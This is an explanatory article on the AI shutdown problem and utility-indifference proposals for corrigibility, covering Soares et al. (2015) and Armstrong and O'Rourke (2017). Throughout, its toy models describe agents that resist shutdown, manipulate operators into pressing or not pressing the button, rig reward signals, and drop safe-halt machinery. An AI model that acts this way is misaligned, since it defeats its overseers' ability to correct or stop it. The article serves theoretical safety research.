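# Utility indifference and claimed proofs of corrigibility, 2017–2021

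## The shutdown problem and the two defects found in 2015

An artificial agent is corrigible if it tolerates or assists correction by its operators, including shutdown and changes to its goals. A pocket calculator is trivially corrigible because it does not plan. An agent that plans ahead can foresee its own shutdown, work out how shutting down would affect its goals, and act accordingly. The shutdown problem is the simplest formal version of this difficulty. The task is to design a utility function (a rule for scoring outcomes) under which the agent shuts down when its operators press a button and has no incentive to cause or prevent the press.

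The shutdown problem took its present form in *Corrigibility* (2015), by Nate Soares, Benja Fallenstein and Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that works on the theory of AI alignment, and Stuart Armstrong of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. They listed five requirements for an agent with a shutdown button and found two serious defects in the most promising design they knew, Armstrong's utility indifference method. Between 2017 and 2021, Armstrong and Xavier O'Rourke generalised the method, and Koen Holtman, a self-funded researcher, published constructions that he said resolved the major open points. Whether they did depends on exactly what the two defects were.

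The button represents correction in general, in a form simple enough to analyze with algebra. None of the four authors expected engineers to use these formulas to install a literal button on a real machine.

### Why an expected-utility maximiser resists shutdown

A utility function assigns a number to every possible outcome. For each available action, an expected-utility maximiser multiplies the utility of each outcome by its probability given that action, then adds up the products. It performs the action with the highest total. In this literature, an incentive means only that one action's total is higher than another's.

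Suppose such an agent's utility is the number of paperclips it makes. It will make 100 if left running and none if its operators switch it off first, and it puts the chance of being switched off at one half. Leaving the off switch alone therefore has an expected utility of 50. Disabling the switch takes as long as making five paperclips, which leaves a utility of 95, so the agent disables it. The agent resists shutdown because a switched-off agent makes fewer paperclips, not because it has a drive to survive. Arbital's *Utility indifference*, an entry in an online encyclopaedia of alignment theory, makes this point with the same example.

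A shutdown routine programmed into the agent works only while the agent cannot rewrite its own code. Once the agent can rewrite its code and correctly predicts how the routine will affect future paperclip production, it has the same reason to delete the routine that it had for disabling the switch.

An agent can have an incentive to resist correction even if it understands what its designers meant. Suppose it maximises some function U and then learns that they intended U′. Switching to U′ would lead to worse results as measured by U, which the agent still maximises, so it has an incentive to block the switch, and perhaps to let its programmers believe that it has been maximising U′ all along. Soares and colleagues expect this of almost any utility function. Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, later supported this expectation with three theorems, which suggest that agents meeting some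 innocuous-looking conditions will often try to cause or prevent a press of the shutdown button, even when they must give up something else they value to do so.

The 2015 paper argues that an agent can still resist shutdown even if it is uncertain about its own utility function and learns from people what to value. In the paper's deliberately crude example, programmers tell an agent to maximise the internal satisfaction of all humans, and they trust that they can voice their dissatisfaction if it does something alarming. The agent then investigates whether opiates or stimulants satisfy people more. It is learning as its designers intended, but it will still resist anyone who tries to turn it off to stop it drugging people. The mistake is in the rule by which it learns, and uncertainty inside that rule gives the agent no reason to let anybody replace it.

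Another approach is to penalise the agent for deceiving the programmers, blocking access to the button, or building new agents without buttons. Soares and colleagues raise two objections, both of which matter for the later proposals. First, a penalty doesn't remove the original incentive. An agent that maximises U still gains if its programmers wrongly believe that U is what they intended, so it looks for ways to influence their beliefs that fall outside the formal definition of "deception". Second, it is a mistake to write a program that searches for ways to harm its designer, even if the designer is confident, correctly, that the search will fail. They compare adding penalties to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerating element to compete with the heating coil, and wanted instead an agent in which the incentive never arises.

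They offered that as a standard for good design, not as a theorem. It rules out basing a safety claim on the size of a penalty when the agent may think of actions that the modeller did not. It doesn't prove that a penalty must fail in any particular model, where the list of possible actions is short and the modeller can check them all.

### The 2015 model and the five desiderata

The model has three steps. The agent takes a first action, a1. The operators then press the button or don't, and the agent makes an observation, o, from which it can tell whether they pressed it. Finally, the agent takes a second action, a2. For each first action, the agent has a probability distribution over observations, so it may believe that some first actions make the operators more likely to press the button. The utility function U(a1, o, a2) scores the whole sequence.

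The agent plans backwards. For any given a1 and o, it works out which second action would maximise U. It then chooses the first action with the highest expected utility, given what it will do afterwards. All the problems arise in that first choice, because it is the only point at which the agent can still affect the button.

The designers start with two functions. The normal goal, U_N, is their first attempt at stating what they want, and they do not trust it; if they did, they would not need a button. The shutdown goal, U_S, rewards shutting down. The task is to combine the two into a single U that meets five desiderata:

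1. U must give the agent an incentive to shut down if the operators press the button.
2. U must not give it an incentive to prevent them from pressing.
3. U must not give it an incentive to press the button itself or otherwise cause a press.
4. U must give it an incentive to build sub-agents (separate systems that act alongside it) and successor agents (what it becomes after modification) only insofar as these also obey shutdown commands.
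5. Otherwise, the agent should maximise U_N.

The list has lasted. Nayebi (2026) still restates these five conditions as the definition of corrigibility.

### Why a fixed reward for shutdown fails

The obvious first try is to splice the two goals together: score the sequence by U_N if there was no press and by U_S if there was. Let U_S pay a fixed amount c for shutting down and something less for anything else. Considered alone, U_S would lead to the same behaviour whatever the size of c, because adding a constant to a utility function, or multiplying it by a positive number, leaves the ranking of options as it was. Next to U_N the size matters a great deal. The value of a first action is now

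E[U; a1] = P(not pressed; a1) × v_N(a1) + P(pressed; a1) × c

where v_N(a1) is what the action is worth under the normal goal if no press follows.

In an invented example, the default action is worth 100 under the normal goal and leaves a 0.5 chance that the operators press the button. The agent can instead talk them out of pressing it, which lowers the value under the normal goal to 98 and the chance of a press to 0.1. If c is 90, the default scores 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 90 = 95 and talking them out of it scores 0.9 × 98 + 0.1 × 90 = 97.2, so the agent manipulates them to prevent a press. If c is 110 and the agent can provoke a press, which also lowers the normal value to 98 but raises the chance to 0.9, the default scores 105 and provoking a press scores 0.1 × 98 + 0.9 × 110 = 108.8, so the agent manipulates them to cause one.

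Theorems 1 and 2 of the 2015 paper generalize this. For any action that loses utility and lowers the probability of a press, there is a value of c below which the agent prefers that action to the default, and for any that loses utility and raises the probability, there is a value above which it does. With the numbers above, the thresholds are 95.5 and 100.5, and any reward between them is safe against these two manipulations. If manipulation loses the agent 0.2 instead of 2, the safe range shrinks to between 99.55 and 100.05, and as the loss approaches zero, only 100 is left. An agent that is good at persuasion can manipulate people with little loss, so the margin for error is smallest with the agents that people would most want to be able to stop.

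Setting the shutdown reward too high may be the more dangerous of the two errors. People install a shutdown button to stop an agent that behaves badly, so an agent that wants the shutdown reward but cannot reach the button could get somebody else to press it by doing harm on purpose.

### From a fixed payment to a correction term

In a model this small, a designer could set c to 100, the maximum the normal goal can yield, and the 2015 paper notes that this would remove the incentive either to prevent or to cause a button press. Outside the toy case, the designer would have to know that maximum while building the agent, and it would have to stay the same, neither of which is realistic. If an agent that starts out exactly indifferent wins a lottery, it has much more to gain from continuing to run, so it starts trying to prevent a press. If its prospects collapse, the fixed reward for shutdown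 becomes worth more than continuing, and it starts trying to get the button pressed.

*A Pedagogical Guide to Corrigibility*, a later walkthrough of the paper, turns this into a casino game. An attendant tosses a coin, covers it with a cloth, and puts $100 in a blue box if the coin landed heads and nothing if it landed tails. A red box holds $50. The player gets the blue box by default, but gets the red box if anyone presses a button within five minutes. While the coin is covered, each box is worth $50 on average, so the player has no reason to touch the button. Once the attendant lifts the cloth, the $50 no longer makes the player indifferent. The player will want to press the button if the coin landed tails, and to keep everyone else away from it if the coin landed heads.

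The same difficulty had come up in 2010, in a forum discussion called *AI indifference through utility manipulation*. One participant imagined an AI that might have a backup copy. Surviving is worth 2 to the AI whether or not the backup exists. Being destroyed is worth 2 if there is a backup and 0 if there isn't, so it averages 1 if both cases are equally likely. Adding 1 to every outcome in which the AI is destroyed makes the averages equal. But if the AI then learns that it has no backup, destruction is worth 1 and survival 2, so it is no longer indifferent.

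Armstrong had an answer to this, because his correction varied with circumstances. *Utility indifference* (Armstrong 2010) describes a person in a room with a finger on a detonator, ready to blow up an AI at the first hint of defection, and an AI that responds by planning to seize the detonator. To set the utility of being blown up equal to the utility of defecting, the designers would have to know the utility of defecting, and if they knew that, they could just set it to minus infinity. Armstrong instead made the AI indifferent to a single chance event, X, between the detonator and the explosives. The signal goes through if X = 1, which nearly always happens, and fails if X = 0.

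The construction sorts all possible worlds in which X takes place into groups with the same history up to X. Each group E has a part E1, where the signal goes through, and a part E0, where it fails. The new utility of each world in E1 is its old utility minus the average utility of E1 plus the average utility of E0. Both parts of every group then have the same average utility, so before X the AI behaves as if it believed that the signal would always fail, although its actual beliefs remain correct. Armstrong wanted X to be something like a quantum measurement, so that its probability would stay fixed whatever the AI did. He also warned that an AI that redesigns itself might keep this feature and still defeat its purpose, for example by raising the value of defecting in worlds where X never takes place. *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015) restates the idea and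 adds that an indifferent AI has no motive to protect the button's wiring and may dismantle it for raw materials.

### Utility indifference in the 2015 model

Soares and colleagues carried the idea over into their three-step model, and in doing so they dropped the chance event. Their version balances the case in which the operators press against the case in which they don't:

U(a1, o, a2) = U_N(a1, o, a2) if o is not a press

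U(a1, o, a2) = U_S(a1, o, a2) + f(a1) if o is a press

The correction term f is the difference between what the agent expects in the two cases:

f(a1) = E[U_N | not pressed; a1] − E[U_S | pressed; a1]

The first part of f adds the utility the agent would have expected if nobody had pressed the button, so the agent has no reason to prevent a press. The second part subtracts the utility the agent expects from the shutdown goal, so the agent gains nothing by causing a press.

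The definition avoids circularity, even though the expectations in f depend on the agent's second action, which depends on U, which contains f. Because f depends only on the first action, it is a constant by the time the agent picks its second. It adds the same amount to every option, so the choice depends on U_S alone. The same argument proves Theorem 3, that an agent which observes a press acts from then on exactly as a U_S maximiser would, so the first desideratum is met.

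What about the first action? Substitute f into the expected utility for the case of a press:

E[U | pressed; a1] = E[U_S | pressed; a1] + E[U_N | not pressed; a1] − E[U_S | pressed; a1] = E[U_N | not pressed; a1]

The two shutdown terms cancel. In the other case U is simply U_N, so the expectation there is E[U_N | not pressed; a1] as well. Since the two cases have equal value, their probabilities drop out of the average:

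E[U; a1] = E[U_N | not pressed; a1]

The design's strengths and defects both follow from this line. When the agent chooses its first action, it maximises the normal goal on the assumption that nobody will press the button. In the earlier example, the default scores 100, while talking the operators out of a press and provoking them into one each score 98. The agent chooses the default because each manipulation loses 2 points, and it won't give up even a fraction of a point merely to change the probability of a press. The designers don't have to find the right value of c to get this result. In a longer interaction, with many actions and observations, they would need a separate bonus and deduction for every partial history, which the paper mentions in a footnote and leaves aside.

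By the paper's own standard, f differs from a penalty, although both are terms added to a utility function. A penalty leaves an incentive in place and counteracts it, and it covers only the actions that somebody thought to list. The term f makes expected utility the same whether or not the button is pressed, for every first action. This removes the incentive for costly attempts to change the probability of a press, but it fails for two other kinds of behaviour.

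### Shutdown that the agent will not pay to preserve

For example, at the start of a construction project, the agent might have to write new software to run all the heavy machinery. It could write the software so that the machines halt safely when the operators press the button, or it could leave that feature out and finish slightly sooner.

Suppose the version with the safe halt is worth 99.99 under the normal goal and the version without it is worth 100. After a press, the shutdown goal gives 0 if everything halts and −1,000,000 if the cranes keep swinging. The correction term is 99.99 − 0 = 99.99 for the safe version and 100 + 1,000,000 = 1,000,100 for the unsafe one. After a press, the safe version therefore scores 0 + 99.99 = 99.99 and the unsafe one scores −1,000,000 + 1,000,100 = 100, so the agent leaves out the safe halt. The subtraction in f was meant to remove the incentive to cause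 a press, but it also cancels the penalty for any damage the agent's choices do if a press occurs.

Theorem 6 gives the general result for an agent choosing between two first actions. If one action is better than the other by ε under the normal goal when no press follows, and worse by δ under the shutdown goal when a press does follow, the agent prefers it, no matter how small ε is or how large δ is. The proof takes one line, because E[U_N | not pressed; a1] does not contain U_S. Time and computing power count toward ε, so the agent would not spend even a few minutes on testing.

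The walkthrough also illustrates this with its casino. A player divides $100 between a red box and a blue one, and a coin toss decides which box the player gets to keep. The attendant promises to top up the blue box to match the red one, so the player puts everything in the red box and no longer cares what goes into the blue one. The blue box represents the world after the shutdown button is pressed. If the agent coordinates a fleet of drones, its designers can write into the shutdown goal that landing them gently is far better than letting them drop, but when making its plans the agent will still give up nothing to be able to land them gently.

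The agent does this out of indifference to the button rather than hostility. If the safe and unsafe versions took exactly the same resources to build, their scores would tie and the agent might build either. This is consistent with Theorem 3, which guarantees that the original agent, running its original code, shuts down on a press. But the design fails the fourth desideratum completely, because the guarantee doesn't cover machinery, sub-agents or the agent's own later code. An agent that rewrites itself will drop its shutdown behaviour if keeping it is even slightly inconvenient.

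Arbital traces the problem to the minus sign in front of the shutdown goal and credits the argument to Yudkowsky and Fallenstein. It describes a dilemma for agents that make more than one decision. If the agent scores the future using today's value of the correction, it will disapprove of its later versions, which will use a different value. If it allows for the later values, anything that ruins the outcome after a press raises the correction by as much as it lowers the value of the outcome, so the agent behaves as though the normal goal were its only goal.

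The defect follows from the design working as intended, not from an error in the algebra. The agent acts exactly as a maximiser of the normal goal would if it assumed that the button would not be pressed, and such an agent gains nothing from machines that stop when it is pressed. Any construction that produces the same behaviour will have the same defect.

### Managing the news

Theorem 4 shows that the agent will not sacrifice any value under the normal goal, assuming no press, to change how likely a press is. This falls short of the second and third desiderata, though it resembles them, because the agent can also influence *when* a press happens and tie it to events it dislikes.

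Suppose the agent observes only whether the shutdown button was pressed and how a fair coin landed. Under the normal goal, heads is worth 10 and tails is worth 0. For its first action, the agent can either watch the coin and do nothing else, or build a tiny arm that presses the button if the coin lands tails.

If it only watches, a press has nothing to do with the coin, and the chance of heads given no press is one half:

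E[U; watch] = 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5

If it builds the arm, the button remains untouched only when the coin lands heads. Given no press, heads is therefore certain:

E[U; arm] = 1 × 10 + 0 × 0 = 10

The agent builds the arm, and would do so even if building the arm reduced the agent's utility by any amount up to 5. The arm does not affect the coin, which still lands tails half the time. When it lands tails, the agent shuts down, and the correction term credits it with the 10 it would have expected if the button had not been pressed, which by then means if the coin had landed heads. Holtman later recalculated this example for his own design.

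The effect is larger at longer odds. An agent that buys a lottery ticket and arranges for the button to be pressed unless the ticket wins values this plan as though it held the winning ticket. It therefore has reason to take extreme gambles and arrange its own shutdown for every result except the best. The agent can also have an incentive to prevent a press. If somebody has already set up an arm that presses the button on heads, the agent expects 0 with the arm in place and 5 without it, so it removes the arm. Removing this arm violates the second desideratum, as building the other arm violates the third.

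This looks harmless with coins, but Soares and colleagues give two cases where it would not be. In the first, the agent realises that its operators would shut it down if something happened that was excellent by its untrusted normal goal, which gives it an incentive to modify them so that they wouldn't. In the second, the agent cannot reach its own shutdown button, so it commits itself to destructive behaviour whenever things go less than perfectly and relies on people to respond by pressing the button.

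The name for this defect comes from the philosopher David Lewis, who in 1981 accused evidential decision theory of "an irrational policy of managing the news". That theory rates an action by how good it would be to learn that one had taken it, so an action can score well because it is a sign of good fortune, even if it does nothing to cause it. Arbital describes another design with the same defect, an agent that gives the normal goal a fixed weight of 75% and the shutdown goal 25%, whatever the real chance of a button press. If an asteroid has a 99% chance of hitting the Earth, this agent takes control of the button and commits to pressing it if and only if the asteroid strikes. It then plans as if the commitment had cut the chance of a strike to 25%.

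A participant in the 2010 discussion had raised a similar objection. Suppose somebody indifferent to dying buys a lottery ticket that loses 1 with probability 99% and gains 99 with probability 1%, which is worth 0 on average, and arranges to be killed if the ticket loses. If the buyer survives, the ticket has won, so an indifferent buyer would seem to value the whole plan at 99. Armstrong replied that his construction equalises only worlds that share a history up to the chance event X, which is whether the detonator's signal gets through, and the ticket has already lost by the time the detonator is triggered. The objector conceded the point. The 2015 model had no such event. It compares outcomes where the button is pressed with outcomes where it is not, and the agent can make a press depend on the coin.

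### How the authors judged their own result

Soares and colleagues concluded that perhaps no simple combination of the two goals in the form they had tried would meet all five desiderata. They thought one of the two defects was more fundamental than the other.

In *Corrigibility*, the failure to preserve shutdown behaviour seems harder to fix, because compensating the agent for value lost if the shutdown button is pressed is close to the core of the balancing technique. The paper notes that Armstrong's variant of the same year avoids this failure but still makes agents act as if they held false beliefs, and so accept bad gambles. It traces the failure to a tension between the fourth and fifth desiderata, since any effort an agent puts into keeping its machinery stoppable is effort not spent maximising the normal goal. Utility indifference gives the agent no reason to spend any effort on this,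 while an agent told to do whatever it takes could use up valuable resources repeatedly verifying that it would shut down if asked. The right amount of effort lies somewhere between, but the desiderata do not specify it. Any later proof that a design satisfies both must therefore assume an amount, explicitly or implicitly.

*Corrigibility* also acknowledges that it assumes a good shutdown goal is available. For a program on a single computer that has barely affected the outside world, shutting down can mean saving its state to disk and cutting the power. But an agent halfway through putting up a building may endanger people nearby if it stops controlling the heavy machinery at once. If it must first take down what it has built, parts of it have to keep running for hours or days after the operators asked it to stop. Any instruction to dispose of dangerous materials before stopping risks being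 carried out in a way that fits the wording but that nobody intended. All the formulas above take U_S as given, so a proof about them applies at most to an agent whose designers have already specified a good shutdown goal. The paper allows that a solution might mean giving up utility maximisation altogether, but it suggests no replacement.

They were more hopeful about solving the problem of managing the news. It seemed to come from conditional reasoning, in which the agent considers how the coin has probably landed *given* that nobody pressed the button. With counterfactual reasoning, the agent would instead consider what would happen if someone reached in and held the button still while leaving the coin alone. The arm would then tell the agent nothing about the coin, and heads would keep its probability of one half. Watching would be worth 5, and building the arm would be worth 5 minus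 the cost of the arm. The paper offers this as a possibility and leaves a detailed investigation to future work.

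## Making rewards depend on events the agent cannot influence

Soares and colleagues left open whether counterfactual reasoning would stop an agent from managing the news. Armstrong already had several methods of that kind, each designed for one problem, such as keeping an agent from dismantling an explosive failsafe. In *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) put these methods into a single formalism and sorted them by purpose.

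"'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards" (2017) distinguishes three aims. Event-dependent rewards give the agent one reward if an event happens and another if it doesn't, without giving it a motive to change the event's probability. Effective disbelief makes the agent behave as if an event will never happen. Seamless transition switches the agent from one goal to another partway through its life and compensates it for the change.

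All the methods use simple operations on the reward, such as multiplying it by a probability or adding a constant, so a designer can apply them to a reward too complicated for anyone to understand. Because the methods remove a motive instead of blocking an action, Armstrong and O'Rourke expected them to work even on an agent far more capable than the people controlling it.

### Unriggable events

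The formalism starts from a world model, which lists the possible states of the world, the actions the agent can take and the observations it can make. The model also gives the probability of each starting state, of each change of state after an action, and of each observation in a given state. A history, h, is the sequence of observations and actions so far, and a policy, π, is a rule that picks an action after every history. The interaction ends after a fixed number of turns. The agent knows the model, but if its own model differs from the true one, the designers must use the agent's model in their calculations.

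An indicator variable, I_X, describes an event X. It assigns each complete history a number between 0 and 1, which is 1 if X happened, 0 if it didn't, and something in between if the history leaves the matter open. Before the end, the agent can only form an expectation of I_X, and that may depend on what the agent goes on to do:

I_X^π(h) = Σ I_X(h_n) × μ(h_n | h, π)

The sum runs over all complete histories h_n, and μ(h_n | h, π) is the probability of h_n given the history so far and the policy. The event is unriggable if, after any history, this expectation is the same for every policy. The agent can still learn about an unriggable event and update its estimate as observations come in, but its choice of actions cannot shift the estimate on average.

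With an unriggable event, a reward that depends on the event is easy to write down:

R(X) = I_X × R_1 + I_¬X × R_0

Here ¬X means X does not happen. The agent weighs the two rewards by the current probability of X and shifts its effort as that probability changes. If X is riggable, the formula doesn't define a proper reward, because the value of I_X partway through depends on what the agent decides later.

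*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the idea with a child who asks one parent which career to pursue and adopts the answer as a goal. Becoming a banker yields a reward of 10 under the banker's goal, and becoming a doctor yields 1 under the doctor's. If the child knows the mother will answer "banker" and the father "doctor", the child can choose a goal by choosing whom to ask, so the process is riggable. The child will ask the mother even if doing so reduces the reward by 1 under both goals, because the remaining 9 is still more than the 1 from asking the father.

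If the parents always agree, the answer is a fact about the world that the child can discover but not change. Armstrong and colleagues call such a process uninfluenceable. Being unriggable is a weaker condition. Suppose each parent is equally likely to give either answer, independently of the other. The chance of "banker" is then one half whichever parent the child asks, so the process is unriggable. But when the parents disagree, the child's choice of parent still determines the career. Ryan Carey, commenting on Armstrong's *Comparing reward learning/reward tampering formalisms* (2020), suggested an analogy with medical trials, in which the agent has no effect on an unriggable process on average, and no effect on an uninfluenceable process in any individual case.

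An agent can exploit the difference between the two. In another example from the 2020 paper, a coin toss decides whether an agent plays chess as white or black, and the agent gets its reward if that side wins. Before the toss, the agent can swap the rewards without swapping the sides, so that it gets its reward if its opponent wins. The reward for a white win and the reward for a black win each still have a probability of one half, so the process remains unriggable, but the agent makes the swap because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

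### The concert robot

Armstrong and O'Rourke's running example is a robot at a concert. It first gives wristbands to attendees who are mature enough to drink, and later it serves drinks. Half the attendees look mature. Two thirds of those are mature, compared with one third of the rest. The robot can give an attendee a wristband, withhold it, or investigate, which reveals whether the attendee is mature but reduces the robot's reward by 1. With probability 1/100, a human then checks the attendee's ID. If the robot got it wrong, the human adds or removes the wristband and the robot loses 1. At the second stage, the robot gains 1 for serving a drink to someone with a wristband and loses 1 for serving someone without one.

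The robot is supposed to use the wristbands to determine whom to serve, but it hands them out itself, so whether an attendee has one is a riggable event.

Suppose the robot gives everyone a wristband. Half the attendees are immature, and the human catches one in a hundred of them, which is 1/200 of the crowd. For each one caught, the robot receives the penalty and loses the reward for a drink. Its expected reward per attendee is 1 − 1/200 − 1/200 = 99/100.

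If the robot instead judges honestly by appearance, its expected reward for an attendee who looks mature is 298/300, because there is a 1/300 chance that the human finds a mistake, and the robot is then again penalized and loses the reward for the drink. Its expected reward for an attendee who looks immature is zero, because it serves a drink only if the human adds a wristband, and the reward for the drink then only cancels the penalty. The average is 149/300, about half of what the robot gets by cheating, so it gives everyone a wristband and then serves everyone who still has one.

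### What would have happened under a default policy

The policy counterfactual replaces the riggable event X with an unriggable one, Y. Roughly, Y is the event that X would have happened if the agent had followed a fixed default policy, π_0. Its indicator is

I_Y(h) = Σ μ(s_0 = s | h) × I_X(π_0, s)

where the sum runs over the possible starting states s. The first factor is the probability that the world started in state s, given what the agent has seen. The second is the probability of X if the world starts in s and the agent follows the default policy. The compound reward then uses Y in place of X.

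Armstrong and O'Rourke prove that Y is unriggable. The agent cannot change how the world started or what the default policy would have led to from there. It can only learn more about the starting state, and it cannot expect further evidence to move its estimate up rather than down.

A suitable default for the robot is to investigate everyone and give wristbands only to the mature. I_Y is then the probability that the attendee is mature, and the robot earns its drink reward by serving mature people, whether or not they have a wristband. When an attendee looks mature, giving a wristband carries a 1/300 risk of a penalty, and withholding it carries a 2/300 risk. Giving it is also more informative. If the human removes the wristband, the robot learns that the attendee is immature and refuses the drink, whereas a wristband added by the human would only confirm a decision to serve. Investigating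 such an attendee is worth −1/3, compared with +1/3 for giving the wristband and then serving a drink unless the human has removed it. The robot therefore gives wristbands and drinks to exactly those it believes to be mature.

In an everyday example from the 2020 paper, an agent is told to maximise whatever reward someone will write in an envelope an hour from now. The agent can then write the reward itself. Tampering with the envelope does not increase its reward if it is instead told to maximise what the person would have written had they never switched the agent on.

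Armstrong and colleagues also simulated the career example on a small grid, with money in one square, a stethoscope in another and a parent in each of two more. They counted the mother's answer as correct. In one run, the agent knew that both parents would answer "doctor". As long as it asked neither, it gave the banker's and the doctor's goals half weight each, so it avoided both parents and went for the money. This was worth 4.9 by the agent's own measure but −0.1 under the correct goal. The counterfactual agent, whose default policy was to ask the mother, already knew her answer, so it went straight to the stethoscope and earned 0.9.

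The method needs a world model detailed enough to support the counterfactual, and observation alone may not determine which model to use. Suppose a coin toss decides X. If the model treats the toss as chance at the moment it happens, the starting state contains no information about the result, so I_Y stays at one half even after the agent has seen the coin. If the model treats the result as fixed from the start but hidden, I_Y moves to 0 or 1. The two models can predict the same observations. An earlier version of the 2017 paper lets the designer choose any such equivalent model.

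The designer also needs a default policy under which X is worth following. Armstrong warns in a forum post, *Reward function learning: the learning process*, that a rule can be uninfluenceable and still bad. An example is "Find out what the adult wants and do the opposite."

The counterfactual has a more basic drawback when used for a shutdown button. The most obvious default is an agent that does nothing. If the real agent starts doing harm and its operators press the button, its reward depends on whether they would have pressed it had the agent done nothing. They would have had little reason to, so the agent carries on. Armstrong and O'Rourke accept that the method is no use to people who want to control the agent in the actual world.

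### Stand-ins for the event

The causal counterfactual lets the actual event X decide what the agent does. It adds two unriggable stand-in events, Y_1, which can occur only if X does, and Y_0, which can occur only if X does not. The reward is

R(Y_0, Y_1) = I_{Y_0} × R_0 + I_{Y_1} × R_1

For example, one very unlikely quantum event could press a button automatically (Y_1), and another could block it (Y_0). Almost always, neither event happens and a person decides whether to press the button. The agent's reward depends only on the rare cases when one of the events does happen. Neither the agent nor the person can affect those cases, so the agent has no motive to influence the person.

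The agent still obeys the person. Once X is certain whatever the agent does, Y_0 is impossible and its term drops out, leaving R_1 multiplied by the probability of Y_1. The agent cannot change that probability, so it maximises R_1. Likewise, it maximises R_0 once ¬X is certain. The proof assumes that each stand-in is independent of the reward attached to it and still has some chance of having occurred. The agent must also be unable to tell a stand-in from the event it stands in for, because if it could establish that a person had pressed the button without any quantum event, both terms would be zero and it would have no reason to prefer one action to another.

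In the robot's case, the human's ID check supplies the stand-ins. Let X be the event that the attendee has a wristband at the second stage. Then Y_1 is "a human checks and the attendee is mature", and Y_0 is "a human checks and the attendee is immature". Both fit the definition, because a human who checks always corrects the wristband. (The paper numbers them the other way round in this example, which matches its general definition only if X is the *absence* of a wristband.)

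Drinks now count only when a human has checked, and in those cases the wristband is correct whatever the robot did earlier. The robot gains nothing by giving wristbands to the wrong people, so at the first stage it only tries to avoid penalties, and it gives wristbands based on people's appearance. At the second stage, it serves anyone with a wristband, since a wristband rules out Y_0, and refuses everyone else. As under the policy counterfactual, it gives wristbands and drinks to those it believes to be mature, but here it uses the wristband to decide whom to serve.

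This construction avoids managing the news. The agent that could build an arm to press its button if a coin lands tails now gains nothing by building it. The normal goal counts only in cases where the quantum event blocks the button, whether the arm or the operators press it, and in those cases the coin is still fair. In a comment on Armstrong's *Corrigibility through stratified indifference and learning*, Jessica Taylor made the general point that "infinite improbability drives", the forum's name for this kind of trick, affect the version of indifference that conditions on the press but not the causal version.

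The causal version also gives the agent a reason to keep its machinery stoppable, which the 2015 formula did not. In the construction software example, if the two quantum events are equally likely, the agent adds each version's values under the two goals, and the version that halts safely has a much higher total.

The drawback is that the agent prepares for a future that is unlikely to happen. Suppose its operators are about to press the button, and the agent knows that the press will almost certainly succeed. If the two stand-ins are equally likely, Armstrong and O'Rourke estimate that the agent will still devote half its efforts to the case in which the operators try to press the button and fail. The fifth desideratum requires the agent to maximise the normal goal until someone presses the button, but this agent gives up some of that goal beforehand. How much it gives up depends on the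 odds of the two events and on the scale of the shutdown goal.

Armstrong had raised a further objection in the forum post *The best value indifference method so far*. A blocked button differs from one that nobody wanted to press, because people who press it and see nothing happen will probably resist. The agent plans for this case, so it may have a reason to manipulate them. *All the indifference designs*, his catalogue of the proposals, adds that people may behave so differently in the two situations that the agent's estimates of value will differ too. The stand-ins remove the incentive to influence the decision to press, but they leave an incentive to manage people's reactions when a press fails.

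### Acting as if an event will never happen

Effective disbelief rests on an observation about betting. Someone who is certain that a coin will not land heads will bet on tails at any odds. So will someone who has ordinary beliefs about the coin but whose gains and losses don't count if it lands heads. Their behaviour is the same, and the second person is easier to build. To make an agent with reward R act as if X were impossible, the designer makes its reward constant whenever X happens:

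R′ = I_¬X × R + I_X × c

The agent still learns normally. Suppose a fairly reliable witness has seen the coin and is about to announce the result. An agent that disbelieves in heads acts as if the witness will probably, but not certainly, announce tails, because witnesses make mistakes. It would act the same way if it knew that the coin had landed tails. Multiplying the reward by the probability of ¬X produces this behavior because it gives more weight to histories in which X is less likely.

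Armstrong and O'Rourke prove that if X is unriggable, the new agent behaves exactly like one that treats X as impossible. The condition is needed because of the term I_X × c. If the agent cannot change the probability of X, this term adds the same amount to every policy's expected value, so the size of c does not affect which policy the agent chooses.

For the robot, X is the event that no human checks the attendee's ID. The robot can't affect X, and the designer wants the robot to act as if a human always checks. The constant can be zero, so the designer multiplies the original reward, including the riggable wristband reward, by the indicator for a check. Giving a wristband to an immature attendee now never earns anything, because the wristband counts only if a human checks, and then the human removes it. For an attendee who looks immature, giving a wristband is worth −1/300 and withholding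 it is worth 0. The penalty for investigating also counts only when a human checks, so its expected size falls from 1 to 1/100, which is still more than the expected penalty of 1/300 for going by appearance. So the robot again gives wristbands and drinks to those it believes to be mature, although it knows that checks are rare.

### Why the button itself is riggable

If X is a press of the shutdown button, effective disbelief makes the agent ignore the possibility of a press. This isn't a ready-made answer to the shutdown problem, because the button is there so that people can respond to what the agent does. If the operators are more likely to press it when the agent behaves badly, the probability of a press depends on the agent's policy, and the event is riggable by definition. Armstrong and colleagues make the same point about learned rewards, arguing that a process humans can modify while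 it runs will almost certainly be riggable.

If a designer applies the formula to the button anyway, c becomes the fixed reward for shutdown that failed in 2015. In the coin example, suppose nobody else will press the button. Watching the coin is worth 5, and building the arm is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × c, which is more than 5 for any positive c. If c is 5, the amount the agent expects from watching, the arm is worth 7.5. A negative c removes the reason to build the arm, but gives the agent a reason to keep its operators from pressing the button.

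The designer could instead divide by the probability that nobody presses the button, so that the agent maximises E[R | ¬X], its expected reward given no press. For an unriggable event, this doesn't change which policy is best, because it divides every policy's score by the same number. But the agent can influence whether anyone presses the button, so conditioning on no press makes it manage the news. It follows the same rule that the 2015 agent used to choose its first action, and again builds the arm.

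Even an unriggable button would not be enough, because the press must also be independent of everything else the agent cares about. Suppose the operators will press with probability one half, whatever the coin does, and the agent can rewire the button so that it goes down exactly when the coin lands tails. The probability of a press is one half either way, so the event is unriggable. With c at zero, leaving the button alone is worth 0.5 × 5 = 2.5 and rewiring it is worth 0.5 × 10 = 5. Any other c adds the same amount to both, so the agent rewires the button, for the same reason that the chess player swaps its rewards.

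A designer can get that independence by applying the disbelief to a later chance event, as Armstrong did in 2010 by making an AI act as if the detonator's signal would always fail. The arm is then useless to the agent, because a press with no effect cannot hide a bad result. But the other defect of the 2015 design remains, because an agent that plans as if shutdown will never work has no reason to build machines that halt safely.

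## Compensating an agent when its reward function is changed

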